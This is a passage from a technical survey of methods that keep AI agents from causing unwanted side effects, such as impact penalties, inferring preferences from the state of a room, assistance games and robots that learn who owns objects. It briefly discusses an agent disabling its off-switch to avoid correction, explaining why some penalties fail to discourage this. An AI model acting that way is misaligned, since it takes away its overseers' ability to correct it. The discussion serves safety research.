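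Attainable utility preservation, the method in *Conservative Agency*, replaces states with objectives. The designer supplies some auxiliary reward functions, which can be random, and the agent receives

R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Qᵢ(s, a) is the highest total the agent could expect to earn on auxiliary function i if it took action a now, and ∅ means doing nothing. The weight λ serves the same purpose as β, and the division keeps the penalty on a similar scale in different situations. Breaking a factory machine makes the agent worse at many objectives, so the penalty is large.

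The vertical bars mean that the agent is penalized for becoming more capable as well as less. This matters when the designers are about to switch the agent off to correct it. Disabling the off-switch would *increase* what the agent could achieve, so an agent penalized only for decreases could do it without penalty. The drawback is that the agent is also penalized for improvements. A robot might be penalized for gluing the handle back on Ben's mug, even though children approve of this kind of unasked repair.

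The future-tasks method from 2020 is based on the idea that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. It picks a random state as an imaginary future goal and rewards the agent now according to how quickly it could reach that state. An agent that has broken the vase can't complete any future task that involves putting flowers in it.

On its own, this reward makes the agent take the customer's sushi, because eaten sushi can't be used in future tasks. Krakovna and colleagues therefore imagine a second agent that has done nothing since the start. If the real agent needs n steps to reach the goal and the idle one needs m, the real agent's credit is γ raised to the larger of n and m. The idle agent can't complete a task that requires sushi the customer has already eaten, so the real agent gets no credit for saving that sushi. In worlds without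 chance events, the method gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability.

### Results in small simulated worlds

Researchers first tested these penalties in gridworlds, which are simulated rooms of a few dozen squares. In the 2018 experiments, relative reachability with the stepwise baseline did well on all three main tests: the sushi, the vase on the belt, and a box that the agent could push either into a corner for good or to one side. The measure based only on returning to the baseline failed the box test with every baseline, because pushing the box either way was irreversible.

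In the 2019 experiments, attainable utility preservation with 30 random auxiliary functions passed all five tests. Relative reachability failed two of them, the off-switch and the vase on the belt. Turner and colleagues attributed these failures to its baseline and to its ignoring increases in reachability, and expected it to pass if they changed both. In a test with a crate that the agent could wedge in a corner, five random functions were enough.

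The 2020 paper counted unwanted events per episode. In the coin tasks, the agent could collect coins faster by pushing boxes into places from which nobody could retrieve them.

| Extra reward | Sushi taken | Vase broken | Box in corner | Boxes stuck, 2-coin task | Boxes stuck, 3-coin task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
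| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Ran out of memory |
| Future tasks, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Ran out of memory |
| Future tasks, with baseline, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

These results show that the choice of baseline and measure matters, but they are weak evidence that a penalty would work in an unfamiliar room. Each gridworld tests for a side effect the researchers already had in mind. In the 2018 paper, they also tried eight values of β for each penalty and kept the one with the best hidden score, which included the side effect. A designer who had such a score for Ana's office could use it instead of the penalty.

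*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a harder test, a game on a larger grid. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The agent earns points for building patterns in marked areas or removing red ones. It earns nothing for green patterns, which are often fragile. The side-effect score measures how far the green cells end up from where they would have been without the agent.

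Wainwright and Eckersley tried a penalty for each cell that differed from its starting state. On building tasks in otherwise static levels, a penalty weight of 1 reduced side effects from 0.35 to 0.21 and the share of the task completed from 48% to 42%. A weight of 2 reduced them to 0.13 and 27%. The penalty backfired in levels where new yellow cells kept sprouting. On removal tasks, a weight of 0.5 raised the disturbance of yellow patterns from 0.09 to 0.91, because the agents destroyed new growth to restore the starting state. When agents only had to find the exit, a weight of 0.1 cut the share of levels completed from 64% to 6.7% without making the agents any safer.

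Turner and colleagues then tried attainable utility preservation in SafeLife with a single auxiliary function, which came from a small neural network trained on random exploration. They compared the resulting agents with agents trained by the same algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Task reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Building, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
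| Removing | About 75% | Similar |
| Building, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Building, with cells that keep sprouting | 39% | 111% |

This is an improvement on the gridworlds, since SafeLife has billions of states and many ways to do damage. But four or eight auxiliary functions worked worse than one, and Turner and colleagues could not explain why. On two of the static tasks, the simple penalty for any changed cell prevented more damage, though agents trained with it also earned less reward. SafeLife also treats all green patterns as equally worth keeping, so it can't show whether an agent would protect Ana's worn rabbit while throwing away the box.

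### Four objects and 81 states

Suppose that each of the four objects on Ana's desk can be on the desk, on a shelf or destroyed, and that the robot can move or destroy one object per step but can't restore a destroyed one. There are 3⁴ = 81 possible states. If the robot destroys the worn rabbit, it can still reach the 27 states in which that rabbit is destroyed, but not the other 54. The undiscounted relative reachability penalty is therefore 54/81, or 2/3. The penalty is the same for destroying the new rabbit, the mug or the box, because nothing in the formula distinguishes the objects.

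The robot gets no penalty for moving Ben's mug to the shelf, because it can move it back. With γ at 0.99, however, the penalty is about 0.003 for moving the mug and about 0.65 for destroying it, roughly 200 times as much. This is a sensible ratio for a robot that knows nothing about Ben. If the robot earns a point for each object it clears off the desk by any means, even a small penalty makes it put all four on the shelf. Ana gets a clear desk and keeps her rabbit, but she also keeps an empty box, and the shelf will fill up once the robot has cleared enough desks.

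But Ana asked the robot to throw away what was not needed. Suppose the designer can't say in advance which objects are rubbish, so he gives the robot a point for each object it throws away. The penalty for throwing away an object depends on how many have already gone. The table gives the penalty under undiscounted relative reachability with a stepwise baseline, and the average penalty under attainable utility preservation with random rewards between 0 and 1 for each state. For simplicity, the second calculation leaves out the division and assumes a discount factor close to 1.

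| Object destroyed | States still reachable | Cost, relative reachability | Average cost, attainable utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 27 | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| Second | 9 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Third | 3 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Fourth | 1 | 0.02 | 0.25 |

Relative reachability penalizes each further loss less than the one before, because fewer states remain to lose. The robot does best by throwing away all four objects if β is below about 4.05 and none if β is higher, so no value of β makes it throw away just one.

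Attainable utility preservation has the opposite pattern, because losing states matters little until only a few remain. With a weight of 20, the average penalty is 0.47 points for throwing away the first object and 1.29 for the second, so the robot would typically throw away one object and stop. Which object it threw away would depend on the random numbers, and it would be the box only one time in four.

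Both methods also fail to penalise harm that leaves the robot's own options intact. *Be Considerate* (2021) notes that attainable utility preservation penalises changes in the agent's own ability to pursue objectives. If the robot puts Ben's mug on a high shelf that only the robot can reach, it receives almost no penalty, even though Ben can't get his mug. It would also receive no penalty for looking through Ana's diary.

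### Whether caution can do without values

Defenders of impact penalties can reply that the penalties are meant for agents that don't know what things are worth. Turner and colleagues argue in *Conservative Agency* that an agent can often keep its options open for the right objective, "even without knowing anything about it", by keeping them open for arbitrary ones. On this view, the robot doesn't need to know that Ana loves the worn rabbit, as long as it avoids doing anything it couldn't put right once she told it.

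Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, turned this argument into mathematics. Suppose that at each step there is a probability p that the agent learns what its designer really wants. Until then, its best policy is to maximise, over time,

(1 − p) · (average reward of the present state) + p · (average of the best total it could earn from here)

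Both averages are over all the objectives the designer might have. The second term rewards keeping options open, and for Ana's robot it favours the shelf over the bin. If Ana looks in before the rubbish goes out, the robot can still do whatever she says.

The proof depends on a probability for each possible objective, which Turner and colleagues acknowledge is hard to specify in practice. They tested attainable utility preservation on 1,000 random objectives in two gridworlds, revealing the true objective after ten steps. An agent using it beat an ordinary agent on 78% of the objectives in the world with the crate, but on only 49% in a world where the side effect was bumping into a person. They were unsure why the results differed. When the true objective was to reach the goal without the side effect, the agent did far better than the ordinary agent in both worlds, and when they reversed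 that objective, it did only slightly worse.

The defence works fairly well when the agent has an easy, reversible alternative and somebody will correct it in time. It doesn't help when the task requires destroying some things and not others, because the agent then needs a reason to choose the box.

### Putting the value judgments back

Krakovna and colleagues suggested in 2018 that the designer could give some states more weight than others, perhaps using human feedback. Suppose that, in the desk example, states in which the worn rabbit survives count ten times as much, and so do states in which the box is gone. The penalty is then 20/21, or about 0.95, for destroying the worn rabbit and 1/6 for throwing away the box. With β at 5, the robot throws away only the box. This works only because the designer already knew that Ana treasures the rabbit and has no use for the box.

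Choosing the auxiliary functions raises the same issue. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. The system might choose a process that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. Changing the size of the penalty doesn't help, because the penalty depends only on mass, not on toxicity. The designer could add auxiliary functions that account for toxicity, but would then have to specify what matters, which the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

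Armstrong (2019), in *Reversible changes*, makes the point with the example of a robot that might kick a bucket of water into a pool on its way somewhere. Whether this matters depends on whether the water was special to somebody. Turner objected that the example relies on unnecessary assumptions about how an impact measure has to work. Attainable utility preservation indeed does not require literal reversibility, but the two rabbits pose the same problem for both methods.

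Describing the world can also involve value judgments. If the robot's list of states records only "two toy rabbits", it could throw away the worn one, buy another of the same model and count the world as fully restored. It can treat this as a loss only if the description distinguishes one rabbit from the other. But if the description recorded every detail, any movement would be irreversible, because the robot disturbs dust and air wherever it goes. Lindner and colleagues warn that an agent that predicts such consequences very accurately may do nothing at all.

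Armstrong holds that low-impact methods need information about some human preferences, but not all of them. For example, a rule that treats personal belongings as distinct objects reflects human values in general but requires no information about Ana. The disagreement is about how much such general judgments can achieve. In the desk example, they are enough for an agent to keep everything safe on a shelf, but not to empty the bin correctly.

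### Replacing the auxiliary objectives with any score

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, generalise attainable utility preservation in two ways, and tried the result on language-model agents. The original method needs Q-values, which are hard to compute outside simulations. Overman and Bayati allow any scoring functions qᵢ, such as the ratings of smaller AI models or a simple safety check. The agent takes the action with the highest value of

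U(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

where U is the agent's own score for the action and a₀ is a cautious default, such as doing nothing.

Overman and Bayati also adjust λ as the agent works. After each action, λ changes by η(ℓ − α), where ℓ is 1 if the action did harm and 0 if it didn't, α is the rate of harm the user will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustment. If α is 0.05, each harmful action raises λ by 0.95η and each harmless one lowers it by 0.05η, so λ has no net change when one action in twenty does harm. They prove that the long-run rate of harm will not exceed α, provided that enough caution always brings the agent back to a safe default.

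For Ana's robot, one score could be the estimated chance that somebody else owns an object, and another the chance that its owner could not replace it. The penalty could therefore use inferred ownership and value directly. But somebody would still have to notice and report each harm. If Ana never told the robot that the rabbit mattered, λ would fall and the robot would become less cautious. The guarantee also covers only the average, so harming the rabbit could be the one mistake in twenty that it allows.

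### Protection against confident mistakes

A penalty still applies when the robot is wrong about what people value, which is a clear advantage over relying on inference. Suppose the robot is 95% sure the worn rabbit is rubbish and thinks Ana would lose 10 points if it threw the rabbit away and was mistaken. The expected loss is half a point, so if throwing an object away earns 1 point, a robot that relied on inference alone would throw away both the rabbit and the box.

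With attainable utility preservation added at a weight of 20, and using the average penalties from the table, throwing away the box incurs a penalty of 0.47 and is still worthwhile. Throwing away the rabbit as well would add 1.29, so the robot leaves it, even though it still believes the rabbit is probably rubbish. The robot's beliefs determine which object it throws away first, and the penalty limits how much it destroys because of those beliefs. Relative reachability would not give this protection, because its penalty falls after the first loss.

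A penalty also works on the robot's first day in an office, before it has seen anyone use anything. It doesn't require a record of who touches what, which the staff might not want the robot to keep, and it covers objects about which nobody has ever expressed a preference. With the right baseline and measure, it also discourages the agent from disabling its off-switch, even if the agent hasn't learned that people want to be able to use the switch.

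Lindner and colleagues suggest also using a penalty as a signal that the agent should ask for feedback. Such a robot would put Ben's mug on the shelf without asking anyone, but would check with Ana before throwing anything away, including the box.

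## Inferring preferences from behaviour and from the state of the world

An impact penalty can limit how much Ana's robot destroys, but to know that it should throw away the box and keep the worn rabbit, the robot needs some estimate of what Ana wants. Preference inference builds this estimate from evidence such as her choices, her instructions, her answers to questions and the state in which she has left her desk.

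### Working backwards from choices

Reinforcement learning searches for the behaviour that maximises a given reward function, whereas inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour, much as an observer does in the naive utility calculus. The programmer usually describes each state by a few features, such as the number of broken vases, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them. The algorithm then estimates the weights from the behaviour.

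People don't always choose what is best for them, so the algorithm also needs a model of how they make mistakes. A common one is *Boltzmann rationality*, in which the probability of choosing an action is proportional to exp(Q), where Q is the total reward the person can expect after taking it. Under this model, a person chooses almost at random between two options of nearly equal value, but almost never chooses an option that is much worse than the other.

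Suppose Alice crosses a room with a vase in it. She loses 1 point for each step, and she needs six steps to go through the vase or eight to go around it. If she doesn't care about the vase, going around leaves her 2 points worse off, and she does it with probability 1/(1 + e²), or about 0.12. If she would lose 5 points by breaking the vase, going around leaves her 3 points better off, and the probability is about 0.95. An observer who sees her go around once should therefore multiply the odds that she cares by about eight.

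The observer still can't tell how much Alice cares, because she would almost certainly go around whether she stood to lose 10 points or 1,000. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that inverse reinforcement learning cannot recover the exact reward function. The paper also drops the usual assumption that people already choose about as well as they can. In its model, a person is still finding out what they like, as Ana would be in her first week at a new desk, and the algorithm has to infer their preferences from choices that get better over time.

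### Evidence in an intact vase

A robot can learn something about Alice without ever seeing her act. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) point out in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that people have usually lived in a room for some time before a robot arrives and have already arranged it to suit themselves. If a fragile vase in a busy room is still whole, somebody has probably been taking care of it. Their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, looks for the preferences that best explain why the room looks as it does.

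The robot sees only the present state, s₀. It doesn't know what Alice did before, so it adds up every history that could have ended there:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ)

Here θ stands for the weights in Alice's reward function, τ is one possible history of states and actions, and the sum covers all histories that end in s₀. The probability of a history is the probability of its first state, multiplied at each step by the probability that a Boltzmann-rational Alice would take that action and the probability that the action would lead to the next state.

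If Alice has crossed the room three times, an intact vase means she went around it every time. With the numbers above, the probability that she did so is 0.12³, or about 0.002, if she doesn't care about the vase, and 0.95³, or about 0.86, if she does. Although the robot saw none of the crossings, finding the vase intact multiplies the odds that she cares about it by about 500.

The algorithm adjusts θ in small steps to make the observed state more probable, using a prior that favours small weights. It then adds the inferred reward to the one the designer wrote, weighting the designer's reward by a number λ.

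Shah and colleagues tested this in five small gridworlds, one with an easy and a hard version. They compared it with an agent that followed only the designer's reward, one that was penalised for any change in the features, and one that used relative reachability.

| Test | Designer's reward alone | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | Simulating the past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the way to a door | Failed | Passed | Passed | Passed |
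| Moving toy train | Failed | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Apples to collect | Failed | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Batteries, easy | Passed | Passed if the penalty was small | Passed if the penalty was small | Passed |
| Batteries, hard | Failed | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Vase far from Alice's route | Failed | Passed | Passed | Failed |

In the train test, the agent with the simple penalty immediately broke the train, because a broken train stays where it is. The new algorithm put no weight on the train's position, since no preference about it would help explain the current state. In the apple test, the designer's reward was zero everywhere, but the algorithm inferred from two apples in a basket that Alice wanted apples picked, and picked some.

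The battery test is the most like Ana's desk, because Alice wants the robot to use something up. A toy train stops unless it gets a new battery, and the supply of batteries is not replenished. In the hard version, the designer's reward was only for reaching a door. Both penalties treated using a battery as damage, so the train stopped. The new algorithm kept the train going, based on the evidence that one of the two batteries was gone and the train was running. It also wrongly inferred that Alice disliked batteries, because that would explain the missing one about as well.

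The last test went wrong because the vase was far from any sensible route between Alice's starting point and her goal. The vase would have survived whether or not she cared about it, so its survival was not evidence that she did, and the robot walked through it. When the robot didn't know where Alice had started, it avoided the vase, because some of the routes it then considered for her would have broken the vase.

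These gridworlds demonstrate the idea well, but Shah and colleagues designed them to show what the algorithm could and couldn't do. They also gave the algorithm the rules of each world and a handmade list of features, including "number of broken vases". As with an impact penalty, the list would have to include a feature that differs between Ana's two rabbits.

They describe other limits too. The inferred reward usually favours leaving things as they are, which conflicts with almost any task. The robot might also pursue a task it has inferred instead of the one Alice gave it. And people value some things they did nothing to bring about, such as oxygen in the air, so simulating their past actions would not reveal that preference.

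### Three house moves and one day on a desk

How long something has survived also affects what a robot can infer from it. Shah and colleagues varied how long the algorithm assumed Alice had been in the room. If this was too short, the robot stayed unsure what she wanted. If it was too long, the robot still learned what not to do, but got worse at inferring tasks like picking apples.

The same reasoning applies to Ana's worn rabbit. Suppose that a toy its owner values survives three house moves with probability 0.9, and one that nobody values survives them with probability 0.2. These numbers are invented, but the difference is plausible, because each move forces people to decide what is worth packing. If the robot starts with no idea whether Ana values the rabbit, Bayes' rule gives

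(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 0.82

The delivery box has been on the desk for one day. Suppose that a valued box survives a day with probability 0.95 and an unvalued one with probability 0.8, and that only 2% of empty boxes matter to anyone. Then the probability that this one matters is

(0.02 × 0.95) / (0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.8) = 0.019 / 0.803 ≈ 0.024

An object surviving for one day barely changes the robot's belief about whether the owner values it. If the robot gains 1 point by throwing an object away, and the owner loses 10 points if they valued it, the robot should discard anything with less than a 10% chance of being valued. It throws away the box and keeps the rabbit, a result that none of the value-blind penalties could reliably produce.

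The result depends heavily on the prior, though. If the robot had started with the same 2% for the rabbit as for the box, the rabbit's survival through three house moves would have raised that only to 8%, and the robot would have thrown the rabbit away. Surviving the moves multiplies the odds by 4.5 whatever the prior, so somebody still has to supply a sensible prior for old soft toys.

The robot can also overestimate how much an object matters if it considers only how long the object has been left in place. If the box stays on the desk for 30 days and the robot treats each day as a new chance for somebody to throw it away, its belief that the box matters rises from 2% to 78%. That would be reasonable in an office where somebody clears the desks every evening. But if Ana has been too busy to tidy up, a worthless box is as likely to still be there as a treasured one, so the belief should stay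 at 2%. Since an ordinary day may not be a real opportunity to get rid of the object, the robot has to estimate how many such opportunities people had, such as a house move.

### Learned features and tidy shelves

A realistic room has too many possible histories to add up, so Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past*, sampled them instead. They trained neural networks to predict which action and which earlier state had probably led to a given state, then applied these networks repeatedly to work backwards from the present. Another network learned the features, so nobody had to write them by hand.

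The method was tested on simulated bodies that run and hop. With a body called the half-cheetah, an agent trained on the true reward for running forward scored about 13,200. The new method, which was not given that reward, scored about 4,600 from a single snapshot of a good runner and 6,900 from ten. It also learned to balance the cheetah on its front leg fairly well from one snapshot. But for running backward, a much simpler method that just rewarded the agent for resembling the snapshots scored higher with ten snapshots, at about 12,800 against 7,900.

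These results suggest that a machine can sometimes learn a skill from a snapshot without handmade features. They are much weaker evidence about side effects. In the gridworlds with vases and trains, Lindner and colleagues went back to handmade features, because a door there is just a location, with nothing from which a network could learn that it matters. With those features, the method worked wherever the original algorithm had.

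Tidying robots have used the present state of a room in a more limited way. Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025), in *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, had 72 people arrange household objects in places such as pantry shelves, fridges and dressers. A robot then had to predict where each person would put further objects, using that person's earlier arrangements and whatever was already on the shelves. Methods that used both kinds of evidence generally did better than those that used only one. The best method was a language model that allowed an object to have several acceptable places.

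The robot in that study never has to decide whether to throw anything away, and it identifies each object only by its category name, so both of Ana's rabbits would be "toy rabbit". Still, one participant grouped mementos on a shelf, and a robot that recognised such a shelf could reasonably treat an unfamiliar object on it as precious.

Fashae, Burke and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, give a robot planner four reasons for putting an object somewhere: it fits there, it is easy to reach, it belongs with related things, or people would expect to find it there. A planner using these reasons can produce arrangements close to people's own. But the reasons don't include who owns the object or a particular person's wishes, such as wanting to see it every morning.

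### Instructions as evidence

Giving an instruction is also something a person does for a reason, so a robot can treat the instruction as evidence of what the person wants instead of as a complete statement of it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) applies this idea to reward functions. In its example, an engineer writes a reward function for a robot that will travel over grass and dirt. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward function doesn't give it a sensible value, and the robot drives into it.

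Their method assumes that a designer is likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour in the setting she has in mind:

P(w̃ | w\*) ∝ exp(β · E[w\* · φ])

Here w̃ is the set of weights the designer wrote and w\* is what she really wants. The expectation E is over what the robot would do with the weights w̃ in her intended setting, φ counts the features it would meet there, and β is how good she is at designing rewards. Because that setting contains no lava, a designer who hates lava and one who doesn't mind it could have written the same reward. The robot should therefore be unsure about lava but fairly confident about grass.

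To act on this uncertainty, the robot samples reward functions that the designer might have meant and chooses the path with the highest worst-case reward across the sample. In simple simulated landscapes, it reliably avoided lava, even when it had only raw sensor readings and no lava detector. The problem became much harder when the designer's reward used the output of a program that sorted terrain into the known types.

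When Ana said to throw away what was not needed, she was probably thinking of wrappers and old boxes. An exception for childhood toys would not have changed what happened to those objects, so a robot reasoning in this way would not assume that her instruction covered the rabbit, even if it didn't know that she loved it.

The drawback is that the robot avoids everything unfamiliar, good or bad. It might never clear an unfamiliar kind of packaging off Ana's desk. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it would even avoid a giant pot of gold. They expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would solve this, and two later papers, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) and *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), developed the method in that direction.

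### Assistance games

In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine observes the person. In an assistance game, both act in the same world and share one reward function, which only the person knows at the start. The machine does well only if the person gets what they want, so it has a reason to watch, ask and hold back while it is unsure. Researchers introduced assistance games in 2014 and 2016 under other names.

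For years, researchers could solve only very small assistance games, usually with ten or so possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistance game in Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see. The assistant predicts what the plan looks like and what the person will do next, then searches for helpful moves. When tested with a simulated person, the assistant built about a quarter of the house and cut the person's moves from 245 to 179. Real players rated it 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human.

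The players were impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. If it had built a wall too high and the player knocked off a block or two, it removed the other extra blocks. That works well when placing a wrong block loses one point and removing it earns the point back. But Ana can't correct the robot this way after the rubbish truck has taken her rabbit.

Laidlaw and colleagues also tested how well different models of human behaviour predicted the moves of five real players. Two models that assumed nearly optimal play, one of which approximated Boltzmann rationality, had prediction errors of 12.2 and 6.9, compared with about 2 for models trained on recordings of the players. Other methods in this section may also predict people poorly, since many of them rely on Boltzmann rationality or something close to it. But simulating the past does not require predicting every move. For the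 rabbit, it mostly relies on people being less likely to throw out things they value than things they don't, which is a much safer assumption.

### Asking about uncertain features

In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) describe an agent that sorts the features of the world into those it may change, those it must not change, and those it doesn't know whether it may change. It leaves the features in the third group unchanged unless the user says it may change them.

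In their example, a robot has to reach a switch across a room. The quickest route would dirty a carpet, and others involve opening a door or moving boxes. Only the user knows whether the boxes contain something fragile. Asking about everything would be tedious, so the robot first works out which features could affect its plan under some set of answers. It never needs to ask about a box that no good route would disturb. If it can ask about only a few features, it chooses the question that minimises its worst-case loss relative to the best question it could have asked.

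That version assumes the robot already knows one safe plan and wants a better one. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) drops this assumption. Using a probability that it is free to change each feature, the robot looks for the shortest series of questions that will let it either find a safe plan or prove that none exists.

The order of the questions affects how many the agent needs to ask. In one of their examples, there are two routes. Both disturb object 1, and each also disturbs one other object. The user allows changes to object 1 with probability 0.5 and to each of the others with probability 0.6. Starting with object 1 takes 1.7 questions on average, because a no rules out both routes. Starting with one of the others takes 2.24, even though the first answer is more likely to be yes.

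The robot would save fewer questions at Ana's desk. It can avoid asking about a carpet if there is another way around it, but it needs separate answers about the box and the mug. The rule would also require the robot to ask about the empty box even if it was 98% sure that nobody wanted it, because the probabilities only affect which question it asks first.

### When an answer is worth the interruption

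A robot could instead weigh the value of an answer against the burden of asking for it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) does this with language models, in an assistance game where messages count as actions. A model lists several things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation. It then simulates answers to a possible question and estimates how much better it could act after hearing them. The agent asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden on the user.

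The table applies the same comparison to Ana's desk. As before, the agent gains 1 point for throwing something away and loses 10 if the owner valued it. It loses 0.3 points for asking a question and gets 0 for leaving the object alone.

| Object | Chance that Ana values it | Throw away | Ask first | Leave it | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery box | 0.024 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0 | Throw away |
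| Worn rabbit, prior of 0.02 | 0.084 | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0 | Ask |
| Worn rabbit, prior of 0.5 | 0.82 | −7.18 | −0.12 | 0 | Leave it |

Without the option to ask, the robot would have thrown the rabbit away because of its low prior. It asks whenever it puts the chance that the rabbit is valuable between about 3% and 70%, so its estimate can be quite rough without doing harm. A confident mistake is still dangerous, because if the robot put the chance below 3%, it would throw the rabbit away without asking.

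Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested their agent on household tasks in which a simulated user had unstated preferences. It satisfied 56–59% of them, compared with 44% for a model specially trained to ask, and it asked about one-fifth as many questions. It also did better than an agent that always asked. When users could easily correct a finished answer, it often waited for a correction instead of asking. Ordinary reasoning models asked less the more they reasoned. This is worrying given the evidence that agents rarely ask about unclear restrictions.

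More than 40% of preferences still went unmet, and another language model played the user. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) includes a study with real people. Training an assistant to ask better questions brought its results closer to what was wanted, while the model produced about 1,400 fewer tokens (fragments of text) per round. The reduction was in its internal reasoning, and the text users could see became slightly longer. So better questions don't have to make an assistant slower, although the study doesn't show whether people would tolerate them while a robot clears their desk.

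### Whose loss it would be

Most of these methods model only one person. Shah and colleagues infer the preferences of Alice, and the assistance games above have one human player. Zhang and colleagues leave the case of a robot that answers to several users for future work. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that many people shape any real environment at once, and expect such settings to need new algorithms.

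If a robot in Ana's office treated everyone as one person, it might correctly infer that somebody wants the mug kept whole. If Ana then told it to throw the mug away, the robot would conclude that the same person had changed her mind, because an instruction is more direct evidence of what she wants than an intact mug. Asking first wouldn't solve the problem either, because the robot would ask Ana, and she might confirm the instruction.

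Adding up everyone's preferences is no better. If Ana would gain 3 points from having the mug out of her sight and Ben would lose 2, a robot that maximises the total would throw the mug away, even though it isn't Ana's. To apply privileged utility instead, the robot has to estimate each person's preferences separately and know which of them owns the mug.

Ignoring ownership also makes an object's survival misleading evidence of its value. People often keep things they don't value because they have no right to throw them out. A broken filing cabinet may stay in a corner for ten years because it belongs to the company and nobody has the authority to get rid of it. An object's survival is good evidence of its value only if somebody entitled to discard it had the chance and didn't.

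### Treasured things that look neglected

Lindner and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. A robot that took the mess as his preference would keep the room messy. The opposite mistake, expecting people to use what they love, is worse because the robot might throw out Neil Armstrong's bag or the foster child's stuffed animals.

Suppose that nobody has touched Ana's rabbit for a year. If the robot thinks an unvalued toy would go untouched for that long with probability 0.9 and a treasured one with probability 0.3, its belief that Ana treasures the rabbit falls from 0.82 to 0.6, and it still keeps the rabbit. If it puts the probability for a treasured toy at only 0.02, its belief falls to 0.09, and it would throw the rabbit away unless it could ask. The evidence about Ana is the same in both cases, so the decision changes only because of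 how often the robot assumes people leave treasured toys untouched, and 0.02 is too low for many adults.

### Adding ownership and object history

Nothing in the mathematics prevents a robot from considering owners. It could estimate two unknowns together, the owner and how much the owner values the object:

P(owner, value | evidence) ∝ P(owner) · P(value | owner) · P(evidence | owner, value)

The cues that children use would then count as evidence about the owner. Suppose the robot is 80% sure that the mug is Ana's because it is on her desk. Someone then calls it "Ben's mug", and people would say this with probability 0.8 if the mug was Ben's and 0.05 if it was Ana's. The remark multiplies the odds that the mug is Ben's by 16, so the robot is now 80% sure that it is his. The statement has outweighed what the robot can see, as it did for the 4- and 5-year-olds who believed the experimenter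 even though they saw Billy with the ball.

An object's history would mostly be evidence about its value. A repair is especially informative, because someone who sews an ear back onto a cheap toy rabbit has put in more effort than replacing it would take. Being a gift from a parent or being kept among other mementos would also raise the estimate. But the robot can't simply multiply the weights of all this evidence together. Worn fur and having been kept through three house moves are both partly signs of age, so treating them as independent would count the rabbit's age twice.

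Knowing who owns what could also reduce the number of questions a robot has to ask. Zhang and colleagues suggest that if all the boxes in a room have the same status, the robot only needs to ask about one. Things with the same owner often have the same status too. If Ben says that everything on the lower shelf is his and should stay there, his one answer covers twenty objects, and as their owner he is the right person to ask.

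Choosing the numbers is harder, because the experiments with children measured how often a child *judged* that a toy belonged to the first person who had it, not how often that person really owns it. To measure that, researchers would have to go into homes and offices, record the cues a robot could detect, and ask people what they own and what they would hate to lose.

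## Robots that learn who owns what

Several groups of roboticists have built systems that estimate who owns the objects around a robot. Some systems wait for people to object, some ask questions, and others watch who handles what.

### Learning from an objection

*That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2018) describes a system for a Baxter robot. For each object, the system stores a separate probability of ownership for each person. These probabilities can add up to more than 1 because two people may own an object together. The system also stores rules that forbid actions, such as throwing away anything that somebody owns, and instructions about individual objects, such as not to throw away a particular wallet.

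The robot can apply a rule even when it is unsure who owns an object. If it estimates a 75% chance that Alexis owns the wallet, and has no other possible owners to consider, it also estimates a 75% chance that the rule forbids throwing the wallet away. It leaves the wallet alone if that probability is above a threshold the user has set.

Tan and colleagues point out that a short objection can contain a lot of information. Suppose the robot picks up a mug and somebody says, "Don't, that's Casey's!" The robot can learn that Casey owns the mug, that it must not pick up this mug, and that it should not pick up Casey's things in general. If the speaker doesn't name an owner, the robot can still learn something by using Bayes' rule:

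P(A owns it | forbidden) = P(forbidden | A owns it) × P(A owns it) / P(forbidden)

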